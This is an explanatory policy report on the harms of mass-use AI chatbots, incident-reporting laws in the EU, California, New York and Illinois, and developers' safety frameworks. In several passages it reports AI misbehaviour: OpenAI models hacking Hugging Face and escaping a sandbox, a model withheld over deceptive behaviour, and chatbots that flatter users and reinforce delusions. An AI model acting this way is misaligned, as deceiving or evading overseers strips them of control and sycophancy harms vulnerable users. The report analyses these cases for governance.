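# How serious the harms of widely used AI chatbots are, and whether they can be managed as systems grow more capable

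## What makes an AI harm serious, and what makes it manageable?

An AI chatbot is a program that answers requests in ordinary language. It runs on a large language model, a system trained on huge amounts of text to continue whatever a person types. People use chatbots to write letters and computer code, look up symptoms, plan meals and talk about their troubles. The best known is ChatGPT, which the American company OpenAI launched in November 2022. In September 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that 1.2 billion people use it every week, according to Engadget's *OpenAI Dev Day 2026* (2026).

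With 1.2 billion users, even a very rare failure happens often. Suppose, to use an invented rate, that a fault in the system seriously harms one user in a million each week, where serious harm means death, lasting injury, grave abuse or a comparable loss. That is 1,200 people a week, or about 62,000 a year if the rate holds and the victims are new each time. A system can therefore be safe for almost everyone who uses it and still do a great deal of serious harm.

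The same arithmetic shows how a developer could test a chatbot carefully and still miss the fault. If 10,000 simulated users each spend a week with the system, the chance that any of them encounters a one-in-a-million failure is about 1%. For a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, the developer needs about three million simulated users. Testers can manage with far fewer if they already suspect the fault, because they can simulate only the kind of user likely to encounter it.

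Any such rate also needs a unit for exposure, which is the number of people, conversations or uses in which a given harm could occur. Weekly users are a crude measure because a person who asks for one recipe counts the same as a person who talks to the chatbot for six hours a day. The reporting period for published figures also changes. According to Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026), OpenAI was still reporting monthly users in June 2026, when it gave a figure of one billion, and has since switched to weekly users.

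### Three routes to harm

A chatbot can harm its user by giving bad advice, as when it confidently but wrongly reassures someone with chest pain, who then stays at home. ECRI, a nonprofit that studies healthcare safety, ranked the misuse of AI chatbots as the top health technology hazard for 2026, according to EMARKETER's *Watchdog raises concerns over consumer use of health AI chatbots*. ECRI's reasons were that the popular models are not designed or regulated for medical use, sometimes give dangerous answers, and tend towards pleasing the user.

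In other cases the chatbot does what its user wants and somebody else is harmed. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025), a study for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, cites reports by Microsoft and OpenAI that state-sponsored hackers from North Korea, Iran, Russia and China had used ChatGPT for phishing, which means tricking people into giving up passwords or access. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) mentions a $25.6 million financial scam that involved general-purpose AI. A single criminal user may have thousands of victims who have never used a chatbot, so the number of users is a poor guide to the number of people at risk.

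Harm can also build up over long use. Tech Policy Press' *We Need to Know More About How AI Is Affecting Mental Health* describes interviews with nine people who had been through what researchers called "AI-induced delusional spirals". More than half had first come to the chatbot for productivity and practical work. Related studies of nearly 400,000 messages from 19 people found signs that user and chatbot reinforced each other's part in the delusion. These were selected cases, so they can show how a spiral unfolds but not how often one happens. This route to harm differs from others because there may be no single bad reply to identify.

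These routes are mechanisms, and more than one of them can lead to the same outcome. A person may die after bad medical advice, in an attack planned with a chatbot's help, or after months of worsening delusion. Stanford Center for Digital Health's *AI Safety* reports that participants in a Stanford University workshop likewise stressed the need to distinguish outcomes, mechanisms and the user's wider circumstances. The distinction matters because each mechanism calls for a different remedy. Better medical answers, for example, would not stop a fraudster and might even make his messages more convincing.

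### Hazards, incidents and near misses

The most widely shared vocabulary for AI harms comes from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body. Perset and Aranda (2024) wrote its definitions in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* after a review of more than 30 frameworks, standards and laws. An AI incident is an event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm. The harm may be to people's health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. Psychological harm counts as harm to health. An AI hazard is an event or circumstance that could plausibly lead to an incident. Hazards include near misses, which are events that could have caused harm but did not.

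In an invented example, a chatbot gives the wrong dose of a common medicine when a user words the question in a certain way. That flaw is a hazard from the day the developer releases the system. If a user gets the wrong dose but a pharmacist spots it, the event is a near miss. If the user takes the dose and falls ill, it is an incident. If the user dies, it is a serious incident, a term whose definition Perset and Aranda kept close to the one in the European Union's AI Act.

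The words "directly or indirectly" make the OECD's definition broad, and other researchers use a narrower one. *Adding Structure to AI Harm* (Hoffmann and Frase, 2023) requires a clear chain of events from the system's behaviour to damage that would not have occurred without it. If a man with a long history of delusions has a breakdown after a chatbot has agreed with them for a month, the OECD's definition could cover his case. Hoffmann and Frase's framework would exclude it unless someone could show that he would otherwise have stayed well. The wider definition will include some cases that the chatbot had little to do with, while the narrower one will miss real harms that cannot be proven. A count of "AI incidents" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which definition was used.

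There is a similar gap for slow harms. Perset and Aranda included "series of events" in their definitions so that small incidents could add up to a serious one. But incident databases rely mostly on news reports of particular events, and Hoffmann says that some harms, such as the effect of AI companions on people's relationships, rarely show up in that form. The severity scale in MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* also rates incidents one at a time and does not capture diffuse harm. This kind of harm could be called a standing condition, because it continues, spreads over many people, and has no single event marking its start or end.

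### What makes one harm more serious than another

Perset and Aranda list eleven dimensions along which frameworks describe harm, from its type to its timeframe. For chatbots, five questions matter most: how bad the harm is for the person who suffers it, how many people suffer it, how likely it is, whether anyone can undo it, and how vulnerable the people were to begin with.

The OECD's list includes severity and reversibility. Likelihood is part of the usual definition of risk, which combines the probability of an event with the severity of its consequences. The list has no separate entry for vulnerability, which is a real omission for chatbots. The National Academy of Medicine's *AI Chatbots For Mental Health* quotes the psychiatrist John Torous as saying that one in three people have turned to an AI chatbot for emotional support. At the same event, Laura Erickson-Schroth of The Jed Foundation,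 a suicide-prevention charity, said that many young people use chatbots for emotional problems without describing it that way, so surveys probably undercount them.

Vulnerable users can also face a much higher risk than the average. Suppose that all 1,200 weekly victims in the earlier example belong to a group that makes up a thousandth of ChatGPT's users, perhaps people in the early stages of a psychotic illness. Each of the group's 1.2 million members then faces a one-in-a-thousand risk each week, a thousand times the average, and over a year about one in twenty of them comes to serious harm. The one-in-a-million figure is still correct as an average, but it is useless to anyone in that group, or to a parent or doctor advising them.

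Multiplying likelihood, severity and the number of people affected works well enough for comparing similar harms, but it goes wrong when losses are distributed differently. It treats a thousand deaths across a thousand towns as equal to a thousand deaths in one. The OECD definitions separate these cases. Perset and Aranda define an AI disaster as a serious incident that disrupts a community or society and may test or exceed its capacity to cope using its own resources. Twelve hundred scattered victims a week would be a large number of serious incidents, but would amount to a disaster only if they began to overwhelm the hospitals, courts or families that have to deal with them. Some people will find that ranking callous, since each death is just as bad for the victim. The practical argument for it is that the institutions that repair damage can still function after scattered losses. Perset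 and Aranda leave each jurisdiction to decide where to set the threshold for seriousness.

### Two meanings of scale

People who worry about AI "at scale" may mean that more people are using the same system, or that the system itself has become more capable. A good many disputes about chatbot safety come from running the two together. It helps to write the total down:

total harm = exposure × harm per exposure

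As more people use a chatbot, more are exposed to its harms. ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users in November 2023, 800 million in October 2025 and 1.2 billion in autumn 2026, a twelvefold rise in about three years, according to OpenAI's public figures in a table in *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology site IT之家. If the harm per user had stayed the same, there would now be twelve times as many victims. If OpenAI had halved it, there would still be six times as many, even though the company could truthfully report that its product had become twice as safe. Harm that grows with use is at least fairly predictable, because last year's harms are a reasonable guide to what will happen next year, only more often.

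Greater capability affects the other half of the formula, and can raise or lower it. A better model should make fewer mistakes about medicines, but it may also give an attacker more help. It may even do damage that no earlier model could have done, and the record of past harms is a poor guide to that. This kind of danger doesn't depend on having many users. In its report on the conference where Altman announced 1.2 billion users, Engadget also wrote that OpenAI's models had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and that OpenAI had reportedly cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a newer model not in public use, over deceptive behaviour.

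Hoffmann found that the risk of harm so far "correlates only weakly with model capabilities". She drew on more than 200 incidents that CSET had reviewed, many of which involved simple, single-purpose systems such as search rankings, and checked her categories against a further random set of 200. Her finding is a good reason to doubt that watching only the most powerful models will prevent most of today's harm. It is a much weaker reason to worry less about future models, because the incidents come from a database that depends on journalists and involve only systems that already existed.

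The two kinds of scale tend to rise together, which is partly why people confuse them. In December 2026 OpenAI extended its "dots", agents that run all the time and act without a prompt, to subscribers on its $20-a-month plan. With the user's permission, dots can sign in to websites and, for some subscribers, make purchases, though the user has to confirm each payment. More than 100 million people pay for ChatGPT, according to Mediasat. The update gave a great many people a more capable product at once, and past rates of harm from conversation alone are an imperfect guide to the harm it may cause.

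### A working test of "manageable"

A harm is manageable, in the sense used from here on, if it meets four conditions:

1. Someone notices it in time.
2. Someone can trace it to the system.
3. Those responsible can correct it faster than it grows.
4. Its losses are bounded and mostly reversible.

This is the report's working test, not a legal or industry standard. It covers only whether people could keep a harm under control, not whether they are doing so or whether the harm is acceptable.

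"In time" means while the damage can still be repaired. In *AI Chatbots for Mental Health*, Grando and Solomonides (2026) give an illustrative case of a chatbot user called Nico, whose condition worsens without any clinician being alerted. When his family raises concerns, his care team cannot see what the chatbot recorded or how it replied over the preceding weeks. The information needed to notice the problem existed, but nobody who could act on it had access to it.

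The same split applies to tracing harms. The developer may have the conversation but rarely learns what the user did next, while the hospital or coroner sees the outcome but may never see the conversation. Psychological harm is even harder to trace because, as Hoffmann and Frase point out, an observer can see its effects but usually not the harm itself. With misuse, the victim often knows that something has happened, but according to Hoffmann, outsiders generally cannot tell which model was used.

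Fixes for chatbot harms have to keep up with growth in the number of users. ChatGPT went from about 900 million weekly users in February 2026 to 1.2 billion that autumn, so a fix that cut the rate of some harm by a quarter over those months would only have kept the weekly number of victims level. The fix also has to keep working after the next update. The models behind general-purpose chatbots change so quickly that safety findings soon go out of date, according to Stanford HAI's *The Complexities of Governing Mental Health AI*. A developer may therefore fix a fault in one version and have to look for it again in the next.

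The requirement that losses be bounded and mostly reversible is the hardest to apply fairly. Money can be repaid and many injuries heal, but death is irreversible, so a harm that kills can never fully meet the requirement. The most one can ask is that deaths stay few and separate, with time after each to prevent the next. This depends on the first failure being small enough to learn from. A wrong answer about a medicine usually is, because it reaches one patient at a time. But an attack that a more capable system makes possible might do most of its damage before anyone could notice the failure, trace it and correct it.

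## When does the law treat an AI harm as serious?

Lawmakers have begun to require AI developers to report serious harms, because harms that nobody has to report are easy to miss. Each law defines "serious" differently. In the European Union, a single death can be enough. In California, and from January 2027 in New York and Illinois, the best-known category requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The definitions also differ in which products and kinds of conduct they cover, and for chatbots those differences often matter more than the number of victims.

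### The EU's definition of a serious incident

The AI Act is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. Article 3(49) defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly" leads to any of these:

- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
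- serious harm to property or the environment

The definition sets no minimum number of victims. The word "indirectly" is important for chatbots because they can usually injure people only through what somebody does next. If a chatbot tells a man that he can safely stop taking his heart medicine, and he stops and dies a week later, the reply contributed to his death. The company probably couldn't escape the definition by pointing out that the choice was his.

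Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires the provider, the company that develops a system and puts it on the market, to report a serious incident to the market surveillance authority of the country where it occurred. The provider must report as soon as it has established a causal link between the system and the incident, or the reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than 15 days after it becomes aware of the incident. If someone has died, the limit is 10 days and a suspicion of causation is enough. The limit is two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure or an infringement of EU law that affects people widely.

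A provider that learns on 1 March of a death it suspects its system helped to cause must report it by 11 March, even if it is still investigating. Article 73 allows the first report to be incomplete. The provider must then investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action. Until it has told the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This constrains companies that update their chatbots often, because a quick fix could destroy evidence of what went wrong.

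### Which chatbots does Article 73 reach?

Article 73 applies only to "high-risk" systems, which most general chatbots are not. A system is usually high-risk because it is part of a regulated product, such as a medical device, or because its provider intends it for a listed use, such as recruitment, marking exams or emergency triage. Article 73 would therefore cover a chatbot that interviews and ranks job applicants, but not a general chatbot that someone confides in, however much harm the conversations did.

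If a chatbot qualifies as a medical device, Article 73 limits reports about it to breaches of fundamental rights, and leaves deaths and injuries to the EU's existing rules on medical devices. A patient's death may still be reported to a regulator, but as a medical-device incident rather than an AI one.

Article 73 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. Six days earlier, an amending law called the Digital Omnibus entered into force and postponed the duties on high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Since Article 73 binds only providers of high-risk systems, it will probably produce few reports before those dates.

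The AI Act required the European Commission to issue guidance on Article 73 by 2 August 2025. The Commission missed that date, but in late September it published a draft that providers could use to prepare (European Commission, *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025). The draft clarifies the definitions, gives practical examples and explains how the duty to report fits with other reporting laws. Latham & Watkins (2025), a law firm, expected the final version to apply from 2 August 2026. The guidance's treatment of "indirectly" matters most for chatbots, since a company that reads the word narrowly will report few cases in which the user made the last decision.

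### The duty on the largest models

ChatGPT and its main rivals are more likely to come under Article 55, which covers providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk when training a model took more than 10^25 computing operations. These providers must keep track of serious incidents and report them "without undue delay" to the AI Office, which is part of the Commission, and to national authorities where appropriate. The duty has applied since August 2025, whether or not the chatbot is high-risk.

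The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the Act, replaces "without undue delay" with fixed limits. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* sets them out:

- 2 days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and the theft of a model's weights, the learned numbers that determine how it behaves
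- 10 days for a death
- 15 days for serious harm to physical or mental health, property or the environment, or for an infringement of fundamental rights

The developer then sends an update every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that. A developer that hasn't signed the Code must still report under Article 55, but hasn't committed to this timetable.

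On paper, a developer in Europe that suspects its chatbot helped cause a suicide must report it within ten days. But developers seldom learn of such deaths, so the ten-day period may often never begin. The developer also decides whether its own suspicion is reasonable, and it has obvious reasons to delay that decision. Establishing that the chatbot helped cause the death is a separate and harder problem.

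### California's catastrophic threshold

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. State Senator Scott Wiener introduced it after Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed his earlier bill, SB 1047, which would have required annual outside audits of the leading AI companies.

SB 53 applies to "frontier models", which are general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the figure at which the EU presumes systemic risk. According to the enacted text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. Any of four events qualifies:

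- Someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights, or changes or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A "catastrophic risk" materializes and causes harm.
- Loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Deception in a test designed to elicit it doesn't count.

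The threshold of 50 comes from the definition of catastrophic risk. This is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property. The harm must arise from a single incident, and in that incident the model must do one of three things:

- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
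- carry out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user

The Act also excludes risks from information that is already publicly accessible in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model. Property can be intangible, which presumably includes data, but a fall in the value of a company's shares does not count as a loss of property.

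SB 53 treats even one injury as serious if it results from tampering with a model's weights or from loss of control, so the common description of it as a law about 50 deaths is only partly right. The law does not define "loss of control", so a lawyer could try to argue that a chatbot was out of control when it encouraged a suicide against its developer's instructions. That reading would be a stretch, because the phrase appears alongside stolen weights and models that deceive their makers.

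### New York and Illinois

New York passed the RAISE Act in 2025 and then rewrote it to resemble California's law. The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, replaces the original article and copies California's statement of intent almost word for word. Illinois followed in 2026 with SB 315. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the definition of catastrophic risk "virtually identical" in the three states and notes that the New York and Illinois laws both take effect on 1 January 2027.

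The reporting rules differ mainly in speed, with New York and Illinois allowing 72 hours and California allowing 15 days. Under Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), the 72 hours start when the developer learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, so a company can't delay the deadline by waiting for its investigation to finish. In New York, reports go to an office in the Department of Financial Services. In Illinois, they go to both the state's emergency management agency and its attorney general.

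All three states require faster reporting in emergencies. If a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes New York's version. The rule applies only to events that already meet the definition of a critical safety incident, so a user being suicidal is not enough to trigger it.

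Illinois also requires the outside audits that California dropped, and large developers must commission one every year from 2028. Its maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, while California's is $1 million per violation. In both states, these penalties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so a $1 million fine for failing to report would be less than 0.2% of a year's revenue for any of them.

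### Laws written for companion chatbots

A separate California law, SB 243, enacted in 2025, covers companion chatbots, roughly those that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. Even if nobody has died or been injured, operators must have a protocol to keep the chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm, and must refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service.

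From July 2027, operators must also report their crisis referral counts to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention each year, and the office must post the data online. A high count could mean that an operator has many suicidal users, or that it is good at spotting them. The count also won't show what happened to people after they were referred.

In September 2026 Newsom signed another bill, SB 1119, or Adam's Law. Lawmakers named it after Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after conversations with ChatGPT, and whose parents have sued OpenAI. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs bills that aim to make social media, AI chatbots safer* (2026), companion chatbot operators must assess risks and, in certain cases, notify parents if their child has threatened self-harm. Unlike a report to a regulator 15 days later, a warning to a parent may reach someone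 who can help while the child is still alive.

### Three cases under six sets of rules

Three invented cases show how differently these laws work. In the first, an adult dies by suicide after months of talking to a general chatbot, and the developer suspects that the conversations contributed. In the second, the developer's own review finds distress in 10,000 users, none of whom has died. In the third, an agent built on the same model breaks into a company without human supervision and destroys data worth $2 billion.

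The table assumes that every law is already in force and covers the people affected. It also assumes that the model is large enough for all the frontier laws to apply, that the developer has signed the EU's Code of Practice, and that the chatbot counts as a companion chatbot under SB 243 but not as a high-risk system in the EU.

| Law | One suicide | Distress in 10,000 users | $2 billion cyberattack |
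|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | No report | No report | No report |
| EU AI Act, Article 55, with the Code of Practice | Developer to the AI Office within 10 days | Developer to the AI Office within 15 days, if the distress is serious harm to health | Developer to the AI Office within 5 days, or 2 if it seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure |
| California SB 53 | No report | No report | Developer to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days |
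| New York RAISE Act | No report | No report | Developer to the Department of Financial Services within 72 hours |
| Illinois SB 315 | No report | No report | Developer to the emergency management agency and the attorney general within 72 hours |
| California SB 243 | No report of the death; operator gives the Office of Suicide Prevention a yearly total of crisis referrals | Operator counts only users it referred to a crisis service, in the same yearly total | No report |

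The cyberattack is the only case that all three state frontier laws cover, and small changes to the facts would exclude it. If a criminal had directed the agent throughout, the attack would no longer fit the part of the definition that requires the model to act without meaningful human oversight. If most of the $2 billion had been lost sales rather than destroyed data, the developer could argue that the damage to property was below $1 billion. Neither change would matter much under the EU's Code, which has no dollar threshold and no requirement that the model act alone.

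It is hard to say whether the harm to the 10,000 distressed users is "serious", because distress can mean a bad evening or a breakdown that puts someone in hospital. A developer that finds signs of distress in its conversation records may not know which it has found, or whether it has anything to report to the AI Office. In the three states, the developer has nothing to report either way, because the distress didn't arise from a single incident and the chatbot did none of the things on the list.

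### One death and fifty-one

Even if the state laws lowered their casualty threshold from "more than 50" to "one or more", the suicide in the table would still go unreported. The laws cover only listed kinds of conduct, and the chatbot didn't help to build a weapon, commit an unsupervised crime or evade anyone's control, at least on the ordinary meaning of those words.

The single-incident rule also excludes harms that accumulate across separate incidents. If a chatbot contributed to one suicide a week, 52 people would die in a year, which is more than the threshold, but SB 53 would not require the developer to report any of the deaths because each would be a separate incident. The developer would have to report a nerve agent release that killed 51 people if its model had helped someone carry it out.

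There is a reasonable case for drawing the line this way. California's legislators wrote in SB 53 that they wanted to alert the public to serious risks from the most advanced systems without burdening smaller companies. An emergency services agency is also better suited to handling reports of chemical attacks than reports of suicides. Many people who die by suicide will have used a chatbot because so many people use them, so a duty to report every such death would overwhelm the agency with cases that the chatbot had nothing to do with.

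That is a good argument against using SB 53 for these deaths, but a much weaker argument for having no reporting duty at all. The EU's approach avoids the problem of numbers by requiring developers to report a death only if they have some reason to suspect their model. California's companion chatbot laws go further than the EU in requiring help for a user in danger, but under SB 243 the state will learn how many people a chatbot referred to a crisis line, not how many of them died.

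### What happens to the reports

Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* explains that California has opened a portal where developers and members of the public can confidentially report critical safety incidents. Under SB 53, the Office of Emergency Services "shall" review reports from developers but "may" review those from the public, so it has no obligation to read a report from a family.

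The public can't obtain the reports through records requests either, according to CalMatters (2025), and companies can have trade secrets removed even from the versions that legislators see. From 1 January 2027, the office must produce an anonymized, aggregated summary for the legislature and the governor each year. New York's first summary is due in January 2028 and Illinois's by January 2029. If there are only one or two incidents in a year, an anonymized summary may have to leave out most of the details that other developers could use.

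Very little is known about what companies have filed so far. At a hearing on 10 August 2026, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, chair of the privacy and consumer protection committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53" (Mission Local, 2026). At the same hearing, a state official said the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents "did not meet the threshold" for a report. The public learned of the attack because the two companies disclosed it.

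KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* attributes this partly to an exclusion for safety evaluations like the one OpenAI was running. But the exclusion in SB 53 applies only to the category for models that deceive their developers, and only to tests designed to elicit such deception. OpenAI was testing hacking ability. The more basic reason is that the other three categories require death, bodily injury or harm on a catastrophic scale, so a stolen password doesn't qualify.

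In August 2026, in the last days of the legislative session, OpenAI urged California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation, and to model behavior that could bypass another company's security and expose its confidential information, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. The proposal would not require a report of a user's suicide. CBS News' *Newsom signs laws protecting California workers from AI risks* reports that at the end of September Newsom left open the possibility of calling lawmakers back for a special session on AI.

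In Europe, Article 73 requires providers to report to the national authority, which must immediately notify the Commission. The Commission lists public trust among the aims of this reporting system, but Article 73 doesn't require any of them to publish a report, or even a yearly count.

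## Where do AI developers draw their own lines?

Laws on serious incidents mostly apply after something has gone wrong. Before that, developers decide for themselves whether an AI system is safe enough to release, and the largest ones do so under two sets of rules. One set covers catastrophes, such as an epidemic started with a chatbot's help, and requires stronger safeguards as models become more capable. The other covers harms that users and the people around them already suffer, including suicides and shootings.

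### OpenAI's definition of severe harm

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) contains the company's main rules for catastrophic risks. It applies to "severe harm", which OpenAI defines as an outcome that kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or that costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI explains in a footnote that its other safety work covers many lesser harms, and that it set a high bar here so that the worst risks would get attention in proportion to their size.

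OpenAI tracks three kinds of ability that could lead to severe harm. For each, it sets two capability thresholds, High and Critical, at which it must have stronger safeguards. A model reaches High if its abilities "significantly increase existing risk vectors for severe harm", meaning they make a known route to catastrophe much easier. It reaches Critical if they could open a "qualitatively new threat vector for severe harm with no ready precedent".

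| Ability | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in making a known threat | Helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a biological threat from start to finish with no human involved |
| Cybersecurity | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automates the discovery and use of valuable security flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems unaided, or invents and carries out new kinds of attack when given only a broad goal |
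| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant | Fully automates AI research, which OpenAI would infer from a superhuman AI researcher or from months of progress at five times the 2024 pace |

A model rated High must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before OpenAI releases it. A model rated Critical also needs them during development, because it could do damage or be stolen before release. OpenAI's rule is to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard.

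OpenAI makes these decisions internally. A Safety Advisory Group of company leaders reviews the test results and makes a recommendation, which top management can accept or reject. A board committee oversees the process. OpenAI may adjust its requirements if a rival releases an equally capable model without comparable safeguards. To do so, it must confirm what the rival has done, announce the change, judge that the change adds little to the overall risk, and remain more protective than the rival.

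A second document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, sets much lower thresholds of 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage. OpenAI wrote it to meet its legal duties in California and the EU, and the thresholds match those in SB 53. An attack that killed 200 people would therefore count as severe under this framework but not under the document that OpenAI uses to define its own approach.

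### The first Critical model

OpenAI had to apply its Critical rule for the first time after concluding on 7 August 2026 that Astra, an unreleased model, might have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. OpenAI described its response on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It had paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run was still on hold, but smaller-scale training continued. OpenAI also said it would revise the Preparedness Framework because it needed a broader approach.

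The attack on Hugging Face was the other reason for the rewrite. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that broke out. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had underestimated what the model could do. Any system that ties safeguards to measured ability has this weakness, because a model whose ability is underrated will get safeguards that are too weak.

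On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating and judged Astra's safeguards good enough for release (*Path to Astra*, 2026). OpenAI had said in its 2025 Framework that it expected to update the document before any model reached Critical. Instead, it rated Astra against the 2025 thresholds while it was still rewriting the Framework. OpenAI described the safeguards it had added, but the 2025 Framework contained no standard for safeguards at the Critical level to compare them with.

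At the end of September, OpenAI published practices for reinforcement learning and called safety cases an "aspirational north star", according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. OpenAI said it was still working on a framework to codify these practices. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from 18 November, sets out sealed-off test environments during research, alignment tests and close monitoring when staff use a model, and defences against misuse and misalignment after release. No full replacement for the 2025 Framework appears to have come out by then.

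### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's main rivals use similar risk levels. Anthropic, which makes the Claude chatbots, published version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. The policy's two levels for chemical and biological weapons are close to OpenAI's High and Critical. CB-1 covers significant help with known weapons for people with basic technical training, and CB-2 covers help with new weapons that could do far more damage than past catastrophes.

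Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses "critical capability levels", at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm if the company did nothing to reduce it. These levels cover mostly the same risks as other developers' frameworks, but in 2025 Google DeepMind added one for harmful manipulation, meaning a model's ability to change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings. OpenAI had removed persuasion from its framework a few months earlier.

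### Harms that happen one at a time

Google DeepMind has been unusually open about what this kind of definition leaves out. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), its researchers Shah and colleagues write that harms that happen regularly do not count as "severe", and they leave it to society to set the threshold. Frequency normally makes a harm worse, so the exclusion needs a reason. The best one is that people can learn from recurring harms, though they may not if nobody keeps track of them.

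OpenAI tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, "net new" and "instantaneous or irremediable", and these tests exclude regular harms. Its definition doesn't exclude them by size. At a hypothetical rate of one victim per million users a week, ChatGPT would seriously harm about 62,000 people a year, and OpenAI never requires the "thousands" of victims in its definition to suffer in the same event.

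Suicides after long conversations with a chatbot fit two of these criteria poorly. A risk is measurable only if it closely follows some ability that OpenAI can evaluate, but a chatbot needs no special ability to agree with a desperate person, and a weaker model may do it more often. The harm also builds up over months, during which OpenAI can correct the model, so the total is neither instantaneous nor beyond remedy, although a correction can't help the people who have already died. Whether the harm is "net new" is more debatable, since no tool available in 2021 could hold intimate conversations with a billion people.

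In April 2025, OpenAI used the same criteria to drop persuasion from its Preparedness Framework, saying that many of the problems it raises needed society-wide solutions. As a result, no level of persuasive ability would trigger extra safeguards under that framework. Fortune (2025) reported that the company would instead address the risk through its terms of service, restricting the use of its models in political campaigns and lobbying and watching for violations. Manipulation does appear in the *Frontier Governance Framework*, but OpenAI calls its approach there "exploratory" and gives mainly political examples, such as election interference.

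### Rules for everyday harm

Developers spread their rules for everyday harm over several kinds of document. Usage policies set out what people may not do with a chatbot, and users who break them can lose their accounts. Other documents are for the developer's own staff and describe how the model should behave. For example, OpenAI worked with clinicians on guides that describe good and undesired responses to users who show signs of suicidal thinking, psychosis, mania or emotional dependence on the chatbot. Graders can then count the undesired responses in a sample.

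OpenAI already tested new models on conversations about suicide and self-harm. In October 2025 it added emotional reliance and other mental-health emergencies to its standard tests for future releases. The change matters because an update can bring back an old fault.

Anthropic published a more general framework for weighing harms in April 2025. It covers physical, psychological, economic and societal harms, as well as harms to personal autonomy. For each harm, Anthropic considers how likely it is, how many people it affects, how long it lasts and how easily the company could reduce it. Unlike a capability threshold, the framework sets no point at which Anthropic must act. It could help a team notice that a companion feature threatens users' autonomy as well as their mood, but two teams could assess the harms identically and still disagree about whether to launch.

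### Would a bad result stop a release?

Under the published rules for catastrophic harms, developers should not release a model that crosses a threshold without adequate safeguards. The rules are much vaguer about what counts as adequate. The Preparedness Framework calls for an "efficacy threshold" for each safeguard, so OpenAI should have some kind of pass mark for each. But *Path to Astra* reports only that the model refused 91.5% of requests in a set of tests designed to extract forbidden hacking help, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and doesn't say what figure would have been too low.

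The rules for everyday harm are weaker still. OpenAI announced its new mental-health tests without saying what score a model had to reach. The nearest thing to a rule is a promise the company made in May 2025, after withdrawing an update that made ChatGPT too eager to please. It said it would treat behavioural problems, such as deception, as possible reasons to block a launch, even if it couldn't measure them exactly. That lets staff stop a release, but outsiders can't tell when they should have done so.

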